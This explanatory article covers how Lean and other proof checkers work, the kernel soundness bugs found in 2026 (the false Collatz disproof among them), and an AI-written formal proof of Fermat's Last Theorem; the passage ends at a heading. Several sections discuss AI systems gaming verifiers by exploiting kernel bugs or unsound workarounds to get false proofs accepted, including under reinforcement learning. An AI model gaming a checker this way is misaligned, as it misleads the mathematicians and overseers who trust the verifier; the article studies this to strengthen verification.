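# Formal proof checkers such as Lean: how reliable they are, and how much of mathematics and science they can check

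## What a proof checker does and what its acceptance means

A proof assistant is a program in which people, and increasingly AI systems, write mathematical statements and proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Researchers have built many since the 1960s, including Automath, Mizar, Isabelle, Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Lean. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and more mathematicians now use it than any other proof assistant.

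A formal proof includes every step, whereas an ordinary journal proof leaves out most of them and relies on a trained reader to supply them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that someone, in practice a computer, has checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Producing one used to take a lot of work. The formal version of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and runs to some 500,000 lines. In 2026 AI systems began to produce millions of lines of formal proofs, and mathematicians now often see new theorems with a note that Lean has checked them. How much that note is worth depends on how often a checker accepts something it should have rejected. It also matters how many of the claims people care about have been written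 in the checker's language.

### From a statement to a proof term

Take a very small theorem: if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. In Lean it fits on two lines.

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor; exact h.right; exact h.left
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces two arbitrary propositions, p and q, and an assumption, h, that p ∧ q ("p and q") holds. The conclusion, q ∧ p, follows the statement's last colon. The second line is a list of tactics, short commands that build a proof piece by piece. Lean starts with a single goal, q ∧ p. The tactic `constructor` splits it into the goals q and p, because proving a conjunction means proving each half. Then `exact h.right` proves q using the right half of h, and `exact h.left` proves p using the left half.

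These tactics leave behind one expression, the proof term:

```lean
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

How a proof term is produced does not affect whether the checker accepts it. In their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) write the same theorem in three styles and get the same term each time.

An expression can be a proof in Lean because Lean treats propositions as types. In many programming languages, every value has a type, such as whole number or text, and the compiler rejects a program that puts text where a number belongs. In Lean, the values of a proposition are its proofs. Proving p therefore means producing a value of type p, and checking the proof means checking that the value has that type. Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* explains that a proof that p implies q is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q.

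A small part of Lean, the kernel, does this check. For the term above it can work from the inside out:

- By assumption, `h` has type p ∧ q.
- `And.right` turns a proof of any conjunction into a proof of its right half, so `And.right h` has type q. In the same way `And.left h` has type p.
- `And.intro` takes a proof of a and a proof of b and yields a proof of a ∧ b. Here it receives proofs of q and p, so the result has type q ∧ p.
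- The surrounding `fun` makes the whole thing a function from proofs of p ∧ q to proofs of q ∧ p, for every p and q.

That type matches the one in the statement, so the kernel accepts the term. If the two halves were in the other order, the term would have type p ∧ q, and the kernel would reject it. A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem goes through the same kind of check, with more rules and many more steps.

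### Why nobody has to trust the author

The kernel receives only the proof term. If a buggy tactic or a guessing language model produces a bad term, the kernel rejects it. Bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten Lean's soundness, as its reference manual points out. Rocq's tactics also build a proof term step by step for a kernel to verify. This design is called the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician who created Automath. It allows the search for a proof to be complicated and unreliable, as long as a small checker verifies the result.

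Lean's official kernel is roughly 8,000 lines of C++, by Freer and Subramanian's count. According to *What is the kernel?*, a page for people who want to build their own, it contains little more than a representation of expressions and declarations, plus operations for inferring a type, reducing an expression to a simpler form, and deciding whether two expressions are equal by definition. Lean can export its proof terms to a file, so outsiders can write independent kernels and run them on the same proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares such kernels, listed 36 of them in early December 2026.

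The argument covers only the proof term, but a Lean file is also a program, and parts of it run while Lean builds it. Those parts can redefine notation so that a familiar-looking statement means something else, tamper with Lean's record of what the kernel has accepted, or damage the user's computer. Lean's guide to validating proofs therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately malicious ones, and recommends a tool named `comparator` for both. A person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports the term, confirms that it proves the trusted statement, and replays it through one or more kernels. According to Freer and Subramanian, such care is warranted even when nobody means harm, because a language model will find workarounds that make code compile, whether or not they are sound.

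### Axioms and the placeholder `sorry`

A chain of justifications has to stop somewhere, and in Lean it stops at the rules of the type theory and at axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when one builds a new type by lumping together related elements of an old one, related elements become equal. One can build the integers in this way from pairs of natural numbers, letting (a, b) and (c, d) stand for the same integer when a + d = b + c.
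- `Classical.choice`: from any type that has at least one element, one may pick an element without saying which.

The theorem `swap` needs none of them. The law of excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false, needs choice.

Users can add their own axioms, including false ones, and Lean cannot test whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. Lean's *Axioms* gives the example of a user who declares the proposition `False` as an axiom and then uses it to prove that 2 = 5, a proof the kernel accepts.

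A more ordinary source of trouble is the word `sorry`, which fills a gap in a proof that the author means to close later. Lean accepts the file with a warning. Large projects depend on `sorry` because a team can lay out a long argument with every lemma unproved and then divide the work. Lean turns each `sorry` into a use of an axiom named `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. A theorem can look finished, with blue check marks beside it in the editor, even when it relies on a lemma several files away that depends on `sorry`.

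The command `#print axioms swap` lists every axiom that the theorem `swap` uses, directly or through other theorems. A clean report contains at most the three standard axioms. If `sorryAx` appears, part of the proof is missing. Freer and Subramanian describe a case from March 2026, the formalization of a result about the Noperthedron, a convex solid that can't have a straight hole cut through it wide enough for a copy of itself to pass through. The team had formalized the continuous mathematics, but had left one `sorry` in place of the computer check of about 18.7 million regions.

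The report can also list an axiom showing that the proof relies on the compiler. Some proofs include a calculation too long for the kernel, and the tactic `native_decide` runs it as compiled code, which can be 10,000 times faster. Accepting such a proof means trusting Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel.

### Mathlib

Almost everyone who proves theorems in Lean builds on Mathlib rather than starting from the bare axioms. Mathlib is a shared library of formal mathematics that Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017, and by October 2026 it had reached about 2.5 million lines. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of which Lean generated automatically, from 770 contributors. Sixty reviewers read submissions, and 28 of them, the maintainers, decide which to accept.

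The reviewers' reading matters because the kernel can check a proof but not whether a definition captures the intended concept. If a contributor defined "prime number" so that 1 counted as prime, Lean would accept the definition, and later theorems about primes would be correct only for that altered definition. The reviewers also keep out stray axioms. Kudryashov and Rute (2025) explain on the Lean community's chat server that maintainers reject any contribution that declares an axiom, rely on Lean's warning to catch `sorry`, and review the kind of code that could introduce either one unnoticed. Kudryashov grants that this is no complete guarantee against someone who sets out to fool them. The maintainers have also confirmed that the library's formal statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, among others, are correct translations, according to *Did you prove it?*, the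 Lean community's checklist for people who believe they have a verified proof.

### A one-sided verdict

When the kernel accepts a term, the formal statement follows from the axioms. A rejection shows at most that the term is not a proof of that statement, and sometimes only that the checker ran out of time or memory. For example, the kernel rejects the version of `swap` with its halves in the wrong order, even though the theorem is true.

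The absence of a Lean proof is even less informative. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was stated in Mathlib for years without a proof, and nobody could have learned from this whether it was true. Lean had no proof of it to accept until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge published one written by AI. To show in Lean that a claim is false, one has to give a proof of its negation that Lean accepts. Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted. If the usual axioms of mathematics are consistent, they can't settle the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets, and neither can Lean's.

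Checking a given proof is mechanical work, very different from finding one. The whole of Mathlib, exported for independent kernels, fills 5.9 gigabytes and 112 million lines, and the fastest program in the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* checks it in 63 seconds. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every statement of logic, whether it has a proof. People and AI systems search for proofs by experience and trial, and may search for a century without success.

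Acceptance also doesn't show that a result is valuable, so a journal still has to decide what is interesting. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich observes in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 is 35.

### Coverage, and verifiers for everything else

According to Lean's introductory textbook, Lean's logic is strong enough in principle for almost any conventional theorem, but people have formalized only a small part of the published literature. The main obstacle is the background material a theorem needs. Before anyone can state a result in Lean, every notion in it must have a formal definition, and those definitions need others. Freer and Subramanian report that formalizing the de Finetti–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem, which concerns infinite random sequences whose statistics do not change when they are reordered, took more than 43,000 lines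 in over 100 files. Most of the effort went into probability theory that Mathlib lacked.

*Coverage* is a measure of what has actually been done. For a given set of claims,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{claims with a faithful formal statement and an accepted formal proof}}{\text{all claims in the set}}.$$

A formal statement is *faithful* if it has the same meaning as the ordinary-language original. A theorem counts toward coverage only if its formal statement is faithful and the checker has accepted a proof of it, so an unproved conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis does not count. A coverage figure is meaningful only for a specified set of results, because the figures for an undergraduate algebra course and last year's journal articles are very different. For many scientific claims, it is hard to say what a formal proof would be. One could formalize the statistics behind a drug trial,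 for example, but Lean's axioms do not imply that the patients took the pills.

A proof checker is a *near-oracle verifier* for the claims it can handle, meaning its acceptance is almost never wrong. A *weak verifier* can judge almost any claim but errs at a noticeable rate. The standard example is a language model that marks written proofs, and a tired human referee is another. The key measure is the *false accept rate*, the share of incorrect claims or proofs that the verifier accepts.

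How far one can trust a weak verifier's approval depends on its error rates and on how many of the proofs it receives are correct. Suppose a model accepts 90 percent of correct proofs and 10 percent of incorrect ones. If half of the proofs it checks are correct, one in ten of those it approves is wrong. If only a tenth are correct, as may well happen when another model is guessing at hard problems, half of those it approves are wrong. People still use weak verifiers because most claims have no formal proof to check.

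### Four questions and an error bound

When a formal proof exists, a reader still has to work out what has passed each check. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has done much to bring mathematicians to Lean, proposed four questions to help with this in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes applying the same questions to one website's own Lean files and reproduces all four headings.

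1. *Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?* Buzzard gives a short definition named `FermatsLastTheorem` which declares that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It compiles all the same, because it only defines a statement and proves nothing.
2. *Does the code compile?* Someone other than the author should run it, and for the largest projects that takes a machine with hundreds of gigabytes of memory.
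3. *Does the code prove the theorem as stated?* A file may state a famous theorem and prove only a lemma, or its proof may rest on `sorry` or a homemade axiom. The axiom report belongs here, and the Lean community's checklist insists on it: nothing beyond the three standard axioms.
4. *Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?* The remedy is to run other kernels. Lean has shipped with four extra ones since version 4.35, as de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced in October, and the command `lake check --paranoid` runs a project through all of them.

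The questions lead to a bound on the chance of error. Suppose a checker has accepted a proof and someone reports on that basis that an ordinary-language claim is true. Let W be the event that the formal statement is not faithful. Let K be the event that the checking failed, so that the software approved a "proof" that does not really derive the statement from the listed axioms. Let A be the event that those axioms are inconsistent. If none of the three has happened, the claim is a theorem. A wrong claim therefore requires at least one of them, and so

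$$P(\text{claim wrong}) \le P(W) + P(K) + P(A),$$

where every probability is taken given that the checker accepted. The inequality holds whether or not the events are independent. It is usually generous, since a slightly misstated theorem may still accompany a true claim, and a faulty kernel accepts plenty of good proofs.

A has a small logical gap. Consistent axioms cannot prove a claim like Fermat's Last Theorem if it is false. A single counterexample would refute the claim by plain arithmetic, which Lean could verify, so the axioms would prove both the claim and its negation. For more complicated claims, A also has to include the possibility that the axioms are consistent and still prove something false, though few mathematicians worry much about this.

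In an invented example, if the chance of an unfaithful statement is 2 percent, the chance of a checking failure is one in 10,000, and the chance of bad axioms is one in a million, the bound is their sum, about 2.01 percent. Making the kernel perfect would lower it by 0.01 percentage points. Having a second expert read the statement could lower it far more.

Lean's manual lists what remains uncertain after its strictest checking procedure, and the items fall under the same three letters. Human error in the trusted statement belongs under W. A fault in `comparator`, a leak in its sandbox, or a bug that affects every kernel at once belongs under K. An unsound logic belongs under A.

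Of the three, A is the one that mathematicians already accept. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some additional large infinite sets. A contradiction in such a system would therefore give a contradiction in a mild extension of the set theory mathematicians already use. One of the new kernels, con-leche, extends the argument to working software. Its developers have a formal proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, assuming this set theory is consistent.

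W varies enormously. It is tiny for a statement that Mathlib's maintainers have vetted, but hard to estimate for one that rests on thousands of lines of AI-written definitions nobody has read.

K depends on who wrote the proof. Honest authors hit a kernel bug only by accident, while a system that tries every route to acceptance may find one precisely because the theorem it was given is false and no valid proof exists. Running several kernels helps, since a bad proof must then get past all of them. But their individual chances of failure can't simply be multiplied, because developers sometimes copy bugs when they port code from one kernel to another. In July 2026, Lean's official kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of a famous conjecture. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes this to a programming mistake rather than a flaw in Lean's theory, which places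 it under K.

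## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture: how the checker itself can fail

The Collatz conjecture, now nearly a century old, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting at 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

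Both kernels were wrong. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof, and reported it. Every statement follows from a proof of `False`, so the same trick would have "proved" the Collatz conjecture as easily as its negation. Lean's developers posted a repair within an hour, as de Moura recounts, and released a new version the same day.

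Kumar seems to have intended the false disproof as a demonstration. A co-author of the article *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, who signs as Max, writes in a comment on the forum LessWrong, where the article appeared, that the disproof was part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses a rival proof checker. Max adds that anyone who reviewed the file could find the cheat.

### Two faults in one proof

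Much of the mathematics in Lean depends on inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their values. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. In a nested inductive type, the new type appears inside an existing one, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type that it generates, then checks the result.

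Some container types take an argument that doesn't affect their contents. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped such arguments before checking them. An expression in one of these arguments could therefore break the typing rules undetected and be used to derive `False`.

Nanoda did inspect that argument, but because of an unrelated fault it did not fully check projections, which take one component out of a structured value, such as the first half of a pair. Kumar's file put a faulty projection in the place that the official kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the file. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's kernels,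 suggested that both faults surfaced in the same month because models had become good enough to find them.

Lean's front end, which turns source text into terms, does check such arguments and would have stopped a definition written normally. The file got around the front end with a metaprogram, code that runs while Lean builds a file and can hand definitions straight to the kernel. Some people proposed restricting metaprograms so that nobody could use them for the attack. De Moura calls this misguided. Lean's design treats everything outside the kernel as untrusted, so the kernel has to reject a bad definition by itself. Even without metaprograms, an attacker could write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the program's memory.

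Lean's guide recommends the `comparator` tool for checking proofs by untrusted authors, but the tool gave no protection when it ran only the official kernel, according to the Lean Language Reference's release notes for the repaired version, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The axiom report gave no protection either, since the resulting proof of `False` used no axioms, according to VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026). VulnCheck entered the fault in the public register of software vulnerabilities on August 20, rating its severity at 6.8 out of 10 and listing every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected.

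### A bug in the program or a flaw in the logic

De Moura described the Collatz fault as a bug in the program. Lean's rules require every argument to have the right type, but the kernel failed to enforce this in one place, and adding the missing check fixed the bug. Proofs that didn't rely on the bug are unaffected, and anyone can confirm this by running them through the repaired kernel.

A flaw in the logic would be much worse, because extra kernels protect only against programming mistakes. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that the rules of Frege's system for the foundations of arithmetic, correctly applied, led to a contradiction. A perfect program for checking proofs in Frege's system would have accepted Russell's proof of the contradiction, and so would ten such programs written by different teams.

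The line between the two is less sharp for Lean than de Moura's description suggests, because drawing it requires a statement of the rules that is separate from the program. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, complains in the LessWrong article that Lean's type theory is to some extent whatever the kernel accepts. Carneiro's project lean4lean is meant to fix this. It contains a formal account of the type theory, a kernel written in Lean, and an unfinished proof that the kernel follows the account. Inductive types were among the parts still missing in August 2026. Carneiro had ported the code for them from the official kernel, and the Collatz fault was copied with it. De Moura expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the fault.

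### The other faults of that summer

Three days before Kumar published, Lean's developers released a fix for a different kernel bug. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Exploiting the bug required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

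After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, which led to six more repairs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies three of the six faults as definite soundness bugs and one as a possible soundness bug. The other two posed no known danger. Only one of the six could get a false proof past `comparator`, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught them all.

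Selsam's next finds were more serious. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes a fault in how the kernel reused past results. To save time, the kernel recorded which expressions it had found equal, and if a equaled b and b equaled c, it took a to equal c. But the kernel's equality test is incomplete, meaning that it sometimes fails to recognize two equal expressions, so its results could depend on the order of earlier tests. An OpenAI agent used this to construct two different proofs of `False`, both of which Nanoda rejected.

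That release also fixed a fault in the test for whether an expression is a proposition. Lean treats propositions differently from other types, and when the kernel could not determine whether an expression was one, it returned "no" instead of reporting an error. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too, but Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would have rejected it.

| Fault | Repaired in | Result with another checker |
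|---|---|---|
| Missing check on one kind of definition (Hulin) | 4.32.1, July 22 | Exporting the proof and rechecking it with the official kernel was enough |
| Unchecked argument in nested types (Collatz) | 4.32.2, July 28 | Current nanoda rejects it; week-old nanoda accepted it; lean4lean had the same fault |
| Six faults from OpenAI's first search | 4.33.0, August 10 | Nanoda caught all six |
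| Equality results that depended on earlier questions | 4.33.1, August 21 | Nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| Wrong answer about what is a proposition | 4.33.1, August 21 | Nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably would not |
| Overflow of a counter used to manage memory | 4.33.1, August 21 | Nanoda was unaffected |
| Errors in old versions of GMP, an arithmetic library | 4.33.1, August 21 | Kernels that do not use GMP catch them |
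| Mismatch between a text function and its compiled code | 4.34.0 release candidate | No help from a second kernel; the axiom report reveals it |

The last row comes from *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code review tool. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a text. When the requested piece starts at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives the empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Someone who evaluated the function both ways could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and then use that to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, with blue check marks beside the proof.

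The kernel was not at fault. The proof used `native_decide`, the tactic that trusts compiled code, and the axiom report listed the extra axiom that this tactic adds. A second kernel would have accepted that axiom like any other. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the bug report, and a contributor corrected the remaining mismatch five days after it.

Other proof checkers have had similar faults. Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, acknowledges soundness bugs in Isabelle and writes that several in Rocq came from how its kernel handles recursive functions and pattern matching.

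### Are second checkers worth their cost?

Paulson drew a harsher lesson from the Collatz case than Lean's developers did. Robin Milner had designed a programming language, ML, in Edinburgh in the 1970s, in which a proof assistant could make "theorem" a protected data type. Only the functions that carry out the rules of logic can create a theorem, so any theorem in the program must have been derived correctly, and the program can discard the derivation. Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants work this way, so they don't need to store proof terms, which take up a great deal of memory.

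Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, published two days after the repair, asks what Lean gains by storing them. The usual answer is that an independent program can check them. Paulson knew of no case where such a program had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and in the Collatz case nanoda had failed too. Paulson compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't start either.

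Paulson also complains about the size of the kernel. In set theory or the simple type theory behind HOL, users assume a few principles and derive inductive types and recursive functions from them. The derivations are tedious, but a mistake in them cannot produce a contradiction, because the kernel checks every step. Lean and Rocq build these features into the kernel, where a mistake can make a contradiction provable. Paulson advises people who care most about soundness to use HOL Light or HOL4, or best of all Candle, a version of HOL Light with a correctness proof. Kumar, whose company uses Candle as its checker, is one of Candle's authors.

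De Moura's account of the bug, published two days later, does not mention Paulson but in effect answers him. The false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs, so independent checking still works if users keep both up to date. In de Moura's view, proof terms also allow the kernel to run in its own isolated process. This matters when a proof's author may be hostile, because a stored proof is plain data that one can examine without running any of the author's code.

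The events of August gave de Moura more support on the factual point. Nanoda rejected false proofs that the official kernel accepted, including both exploits of the equality fault. But the people who built those proofs were looking for bugs and knew the proofs were invalid, so Paulson could still say that no second checker has exposed an error that everyone had missed.

Paulson's point about kernel size is stronger. The Collatz fault and several later faults involved inductive types, and Lean's developers have started moving in the direction he recommends. Breitner has built a tool, lean-inductive-models, that translates inductive types into simpler forms and checks those. Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels.

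### How much a second kernel helps

Suppose the official kernel accepts one in 1,000 of the bad proofs it receives, and a second kernel has the same record. The chance that both accept a given bad proof is

$$P(\text{both accept}) = P(\text{first accepts}) \times P(\text{second accepts} \mid \text{first accepts}).$$

If the kernels fail independently, the last factor is still 1/1,000, and the product is one in a million. If the second kernel is a copy with all the same bugs, the last factor is 1 and the chance stays at one in 1,000.

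The summer's bugs give a rough idea of where nanoda falls between these extremes. Four of the kernel bugs appear to have allowed false proofs that passed the official kernel even after export: the Collatz fault, one of OpenAI's first six, the equality fault and the proposition fault. A current nanoda rejects the false proof in three of these cases and accepted it in one. If nanoda accepts a quarter of the bad proofs that the official kernel accepts, the chance that both accept a bad proof is one in 4,000, compared with one in 1,000 for the official kernel alone and one in a million if the two were independent. Four cases are far too few for a real estimate, but they make one in a million implausible.

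Kernels that share no code can still fail on the same proof, because their programmers can misread the same subtle rule or take the same shortcut. The Lean Kernel Arena tests 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. In late November 2026, nine of the checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine accepted the same one. Two pairs among the six look like variants of one program, but checkers written in different languages also had failures in common. Nanoclo, written in Rust, accepted two invalid proofs, and lazylean, written in C++, accepted three, including both of nanoclo's. If the failures had been random, the chance of lazylean's three including both of nanoclo's would have been about 1 in 1,550.

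None of the five kernels that come with Lean accepted any of the 97. This is only partly reassuring, because the tests include faults that Lean's developers had already found and fixed.

Two programs can also share code that neither author wrote. In *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Chow (2025) asked whether a supposedly independent check would really be independent if it used the same version of GMP, the library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Nine months later, Lean's developers found that their standard Linux releases contained an old version of GMP with bugs that could produce wrong results, and replaced it.

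A kernel derived from the official one can still be useful. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean is such a kernel and "not really an independent implementation". Lean4lean inherited the Collatz fault, which the current version of nanoda catches. But lean4lean probably lacks the proposition fault that nanoda shared with the official kernel, so using both protects against more faults than using either alone.

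This arithmetic assumes that bad proofs arrive more or less at random. The two faults behind the Collatz file were unrelated, about as independent as faults can be, yet the file exploited both at once. When an author can search for a false proof, reliability depends on whether any such proof passes every kernel and how much work it takes to find one.

### Lean's response

Lean's new `lake check` command exports a project and rechecks it with a stripped-down copy of the official kernel. The whole process runs in a sandbox, which users are advised not to turn off. The stricter `--paranoid` mode adds nanoda, lean4lean and two new kernels, con-leche and con-ron. De Moura says it also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, which might otherwise lead to a wrong answer without warning.

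Con-leche is the first Lean kernel with a consistency proof. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the program and the proof, under heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof provides a set-theoretic model, following earlier work by Carneiro, in which each type corresponds to a set and the type's values correspond to the set's elements. `False` corresponds to the empty set. A proof of `False` would have to be an element of the empty set, so con-leche can never accept one.

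This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the false Collatz disproof, without slowing down checking. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes roughly 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent, and it leaves three other gaps. First, the official kernel checked the consistency proof, so a kernel bug could have let a bad proof through, although other kernels can recheck it. Second, the proof covers the source code, but the running program also depends on Lean's compiler, memory management and arithmetic library. The summer's memory and GMP faults were in these parts. Third, the proof does not guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof. It declined six of 150 valid tests in the Lean Kernel Arena.

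Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, addresses the compiler gap. Breitner used AI to write the translation, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that it follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Rust's compiler is unlikely to have the same fault as Lean's, so a proof that passes both programs probably didn't pass because of a compiler fault. In October, de Moura expected the verification of lean4lean to be finished within a few months as well.

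Very large projects are still hard to check with a second kernel. One recent project has more than 50 million lines, about 20 times as many as Mathlib, and some people in the Lean community are proposing libraries of over a billion. Projects of that size most need a second kernel, because no person could read them. But de Moura concedes that the present method, which exports everything and rechecks it from the beginning, will not work for them.

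### Honest authors and rewarded ones

The faults found over the summer are unlikely to affect a mathematician who writes a proof in Lean, or who uses an AI system to fill in steps and reads the result. De Moura describes the Collatz fault and OpenAI's first six as reachable only through metaprograms. To trigger one of them, an author has to construct a malformed definition and bypass the front end, which people do not do by accident. The memory fault required a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory and a 32-bit counter driven past its maximum. If the mathematician's proof passes a recent version of the official kernel and has a clean axiom report, K, the chance that the checking failed, contributes very little to the error bound.

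The risk is different when reinforcement learning rewards an AI system each time the checker accepts a proof, because training strengthens whatever behavior led to a reward. If the model happens to exploit a kernel bug while trying to prove a false statement, it becomes more likely to do so again, and one bug is enough to get any number of false theorems accepted.

Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether such a proof will get past experts. Max wins if, within a year of their article, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes `comparator`, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and its flaw takes 48 hours or more to find. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

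Max argues that AI companies have a financial incentive to train models on tasks that can be checked automatically, that theorem proving is the best source of such tasks, and that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. Max also thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately looked for all the kernel bugs it found, or discovered some when a model exploited them during training.

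Thomas also expects more bugs, and expects AI systems to exploit them, but doubts that the cheating would stay hidden for two days. The exported proof is inert data that experts can inspect in many ways, and a trick that works on a kernel tends to look odd in at least one of them. Lean's front end, for instance, rejects the bad definition in the Collatz file when someone writes it back out as ordinary source code. A text search can also often find the code needed to get around the front end, because that code is distinctive.

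Thomas's argument is strongest for short files. Language models can now easily produce 100 million lines of code, and Thomas worries that an exploit could be buried in a very large file. Thomas also admits to having thought less about proofs in which the kernel works perfectly but the statement is wrong.

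## Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines: what formalization costs

Fermat's Last Theorem is the kind of claim that suits a proof checker best, because its statement is short but its proof is beyond most mathematicians. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, but a reviewer's question soon exposed a gap. Wiles spent a year repairing it, first alone and then with Richard Taylor. The proof published in 1995 runs to 129 pages and depends on decades of earlier work.

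On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. The goal of Buzzard's formalization project for its funding period, 2024 to 2029, was only to reduce the theorem to results that specialists knew by the late 1980s.

### Eleven days in August

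Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds formalization tools, wanted to see whether Claude could make any progress on the theorem. The first attempts failed. The agents had some early success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

The next attempt used Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group that DAPLab (2026) describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent facing a hard statement can post several easier ones and prove the hard one assuming they hold. Other agents then work on the easier ones in parallel. The platform keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so Lean can check one step without loading the proofs of everything beneath it. An agent that has lost track of the plan can look up which statements are still open.

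Agents in such a system can spend days looking for a proof of a false statement, so other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it. On the last day, a reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing through a case in words. A second agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to write a proof. The reviewers were not very reliable, but their mistakes could only waste time, because the kernel checked every proof.

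According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Earlier human work still mattered a great deal. The proof builds on Mathlib, and 106 of its files adapt code from Buzzard's project and from a formalization of an easier case. The agents also had a published argument to follow, a 1995 exposition of Wiles's proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor. In outline, it goes like this:

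1. Suppose aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5. (Older proofs cover the exponents 3 and 4, and every other exponent reduces to one of these cases.) The numbers define an elliptic curve, the Frey curve, with equation y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).
2. The symmetries of the algebraic numbers permute certain points on this curve. Work by Barry Mazur shows that this action is irreducible, meaning that it doesn't break up into simpler ones.
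3. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular: its arithmetic matches that of a modular form, a function with an unusual amount of symmetry.
4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then produces a modular form of a very restricted kind. No form of that kind exists, so neither do a, b and c.

The agents were poor at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's argument would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. They proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on August 17, and the theorem itself followed within seconds.

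### Checking 13 million lines

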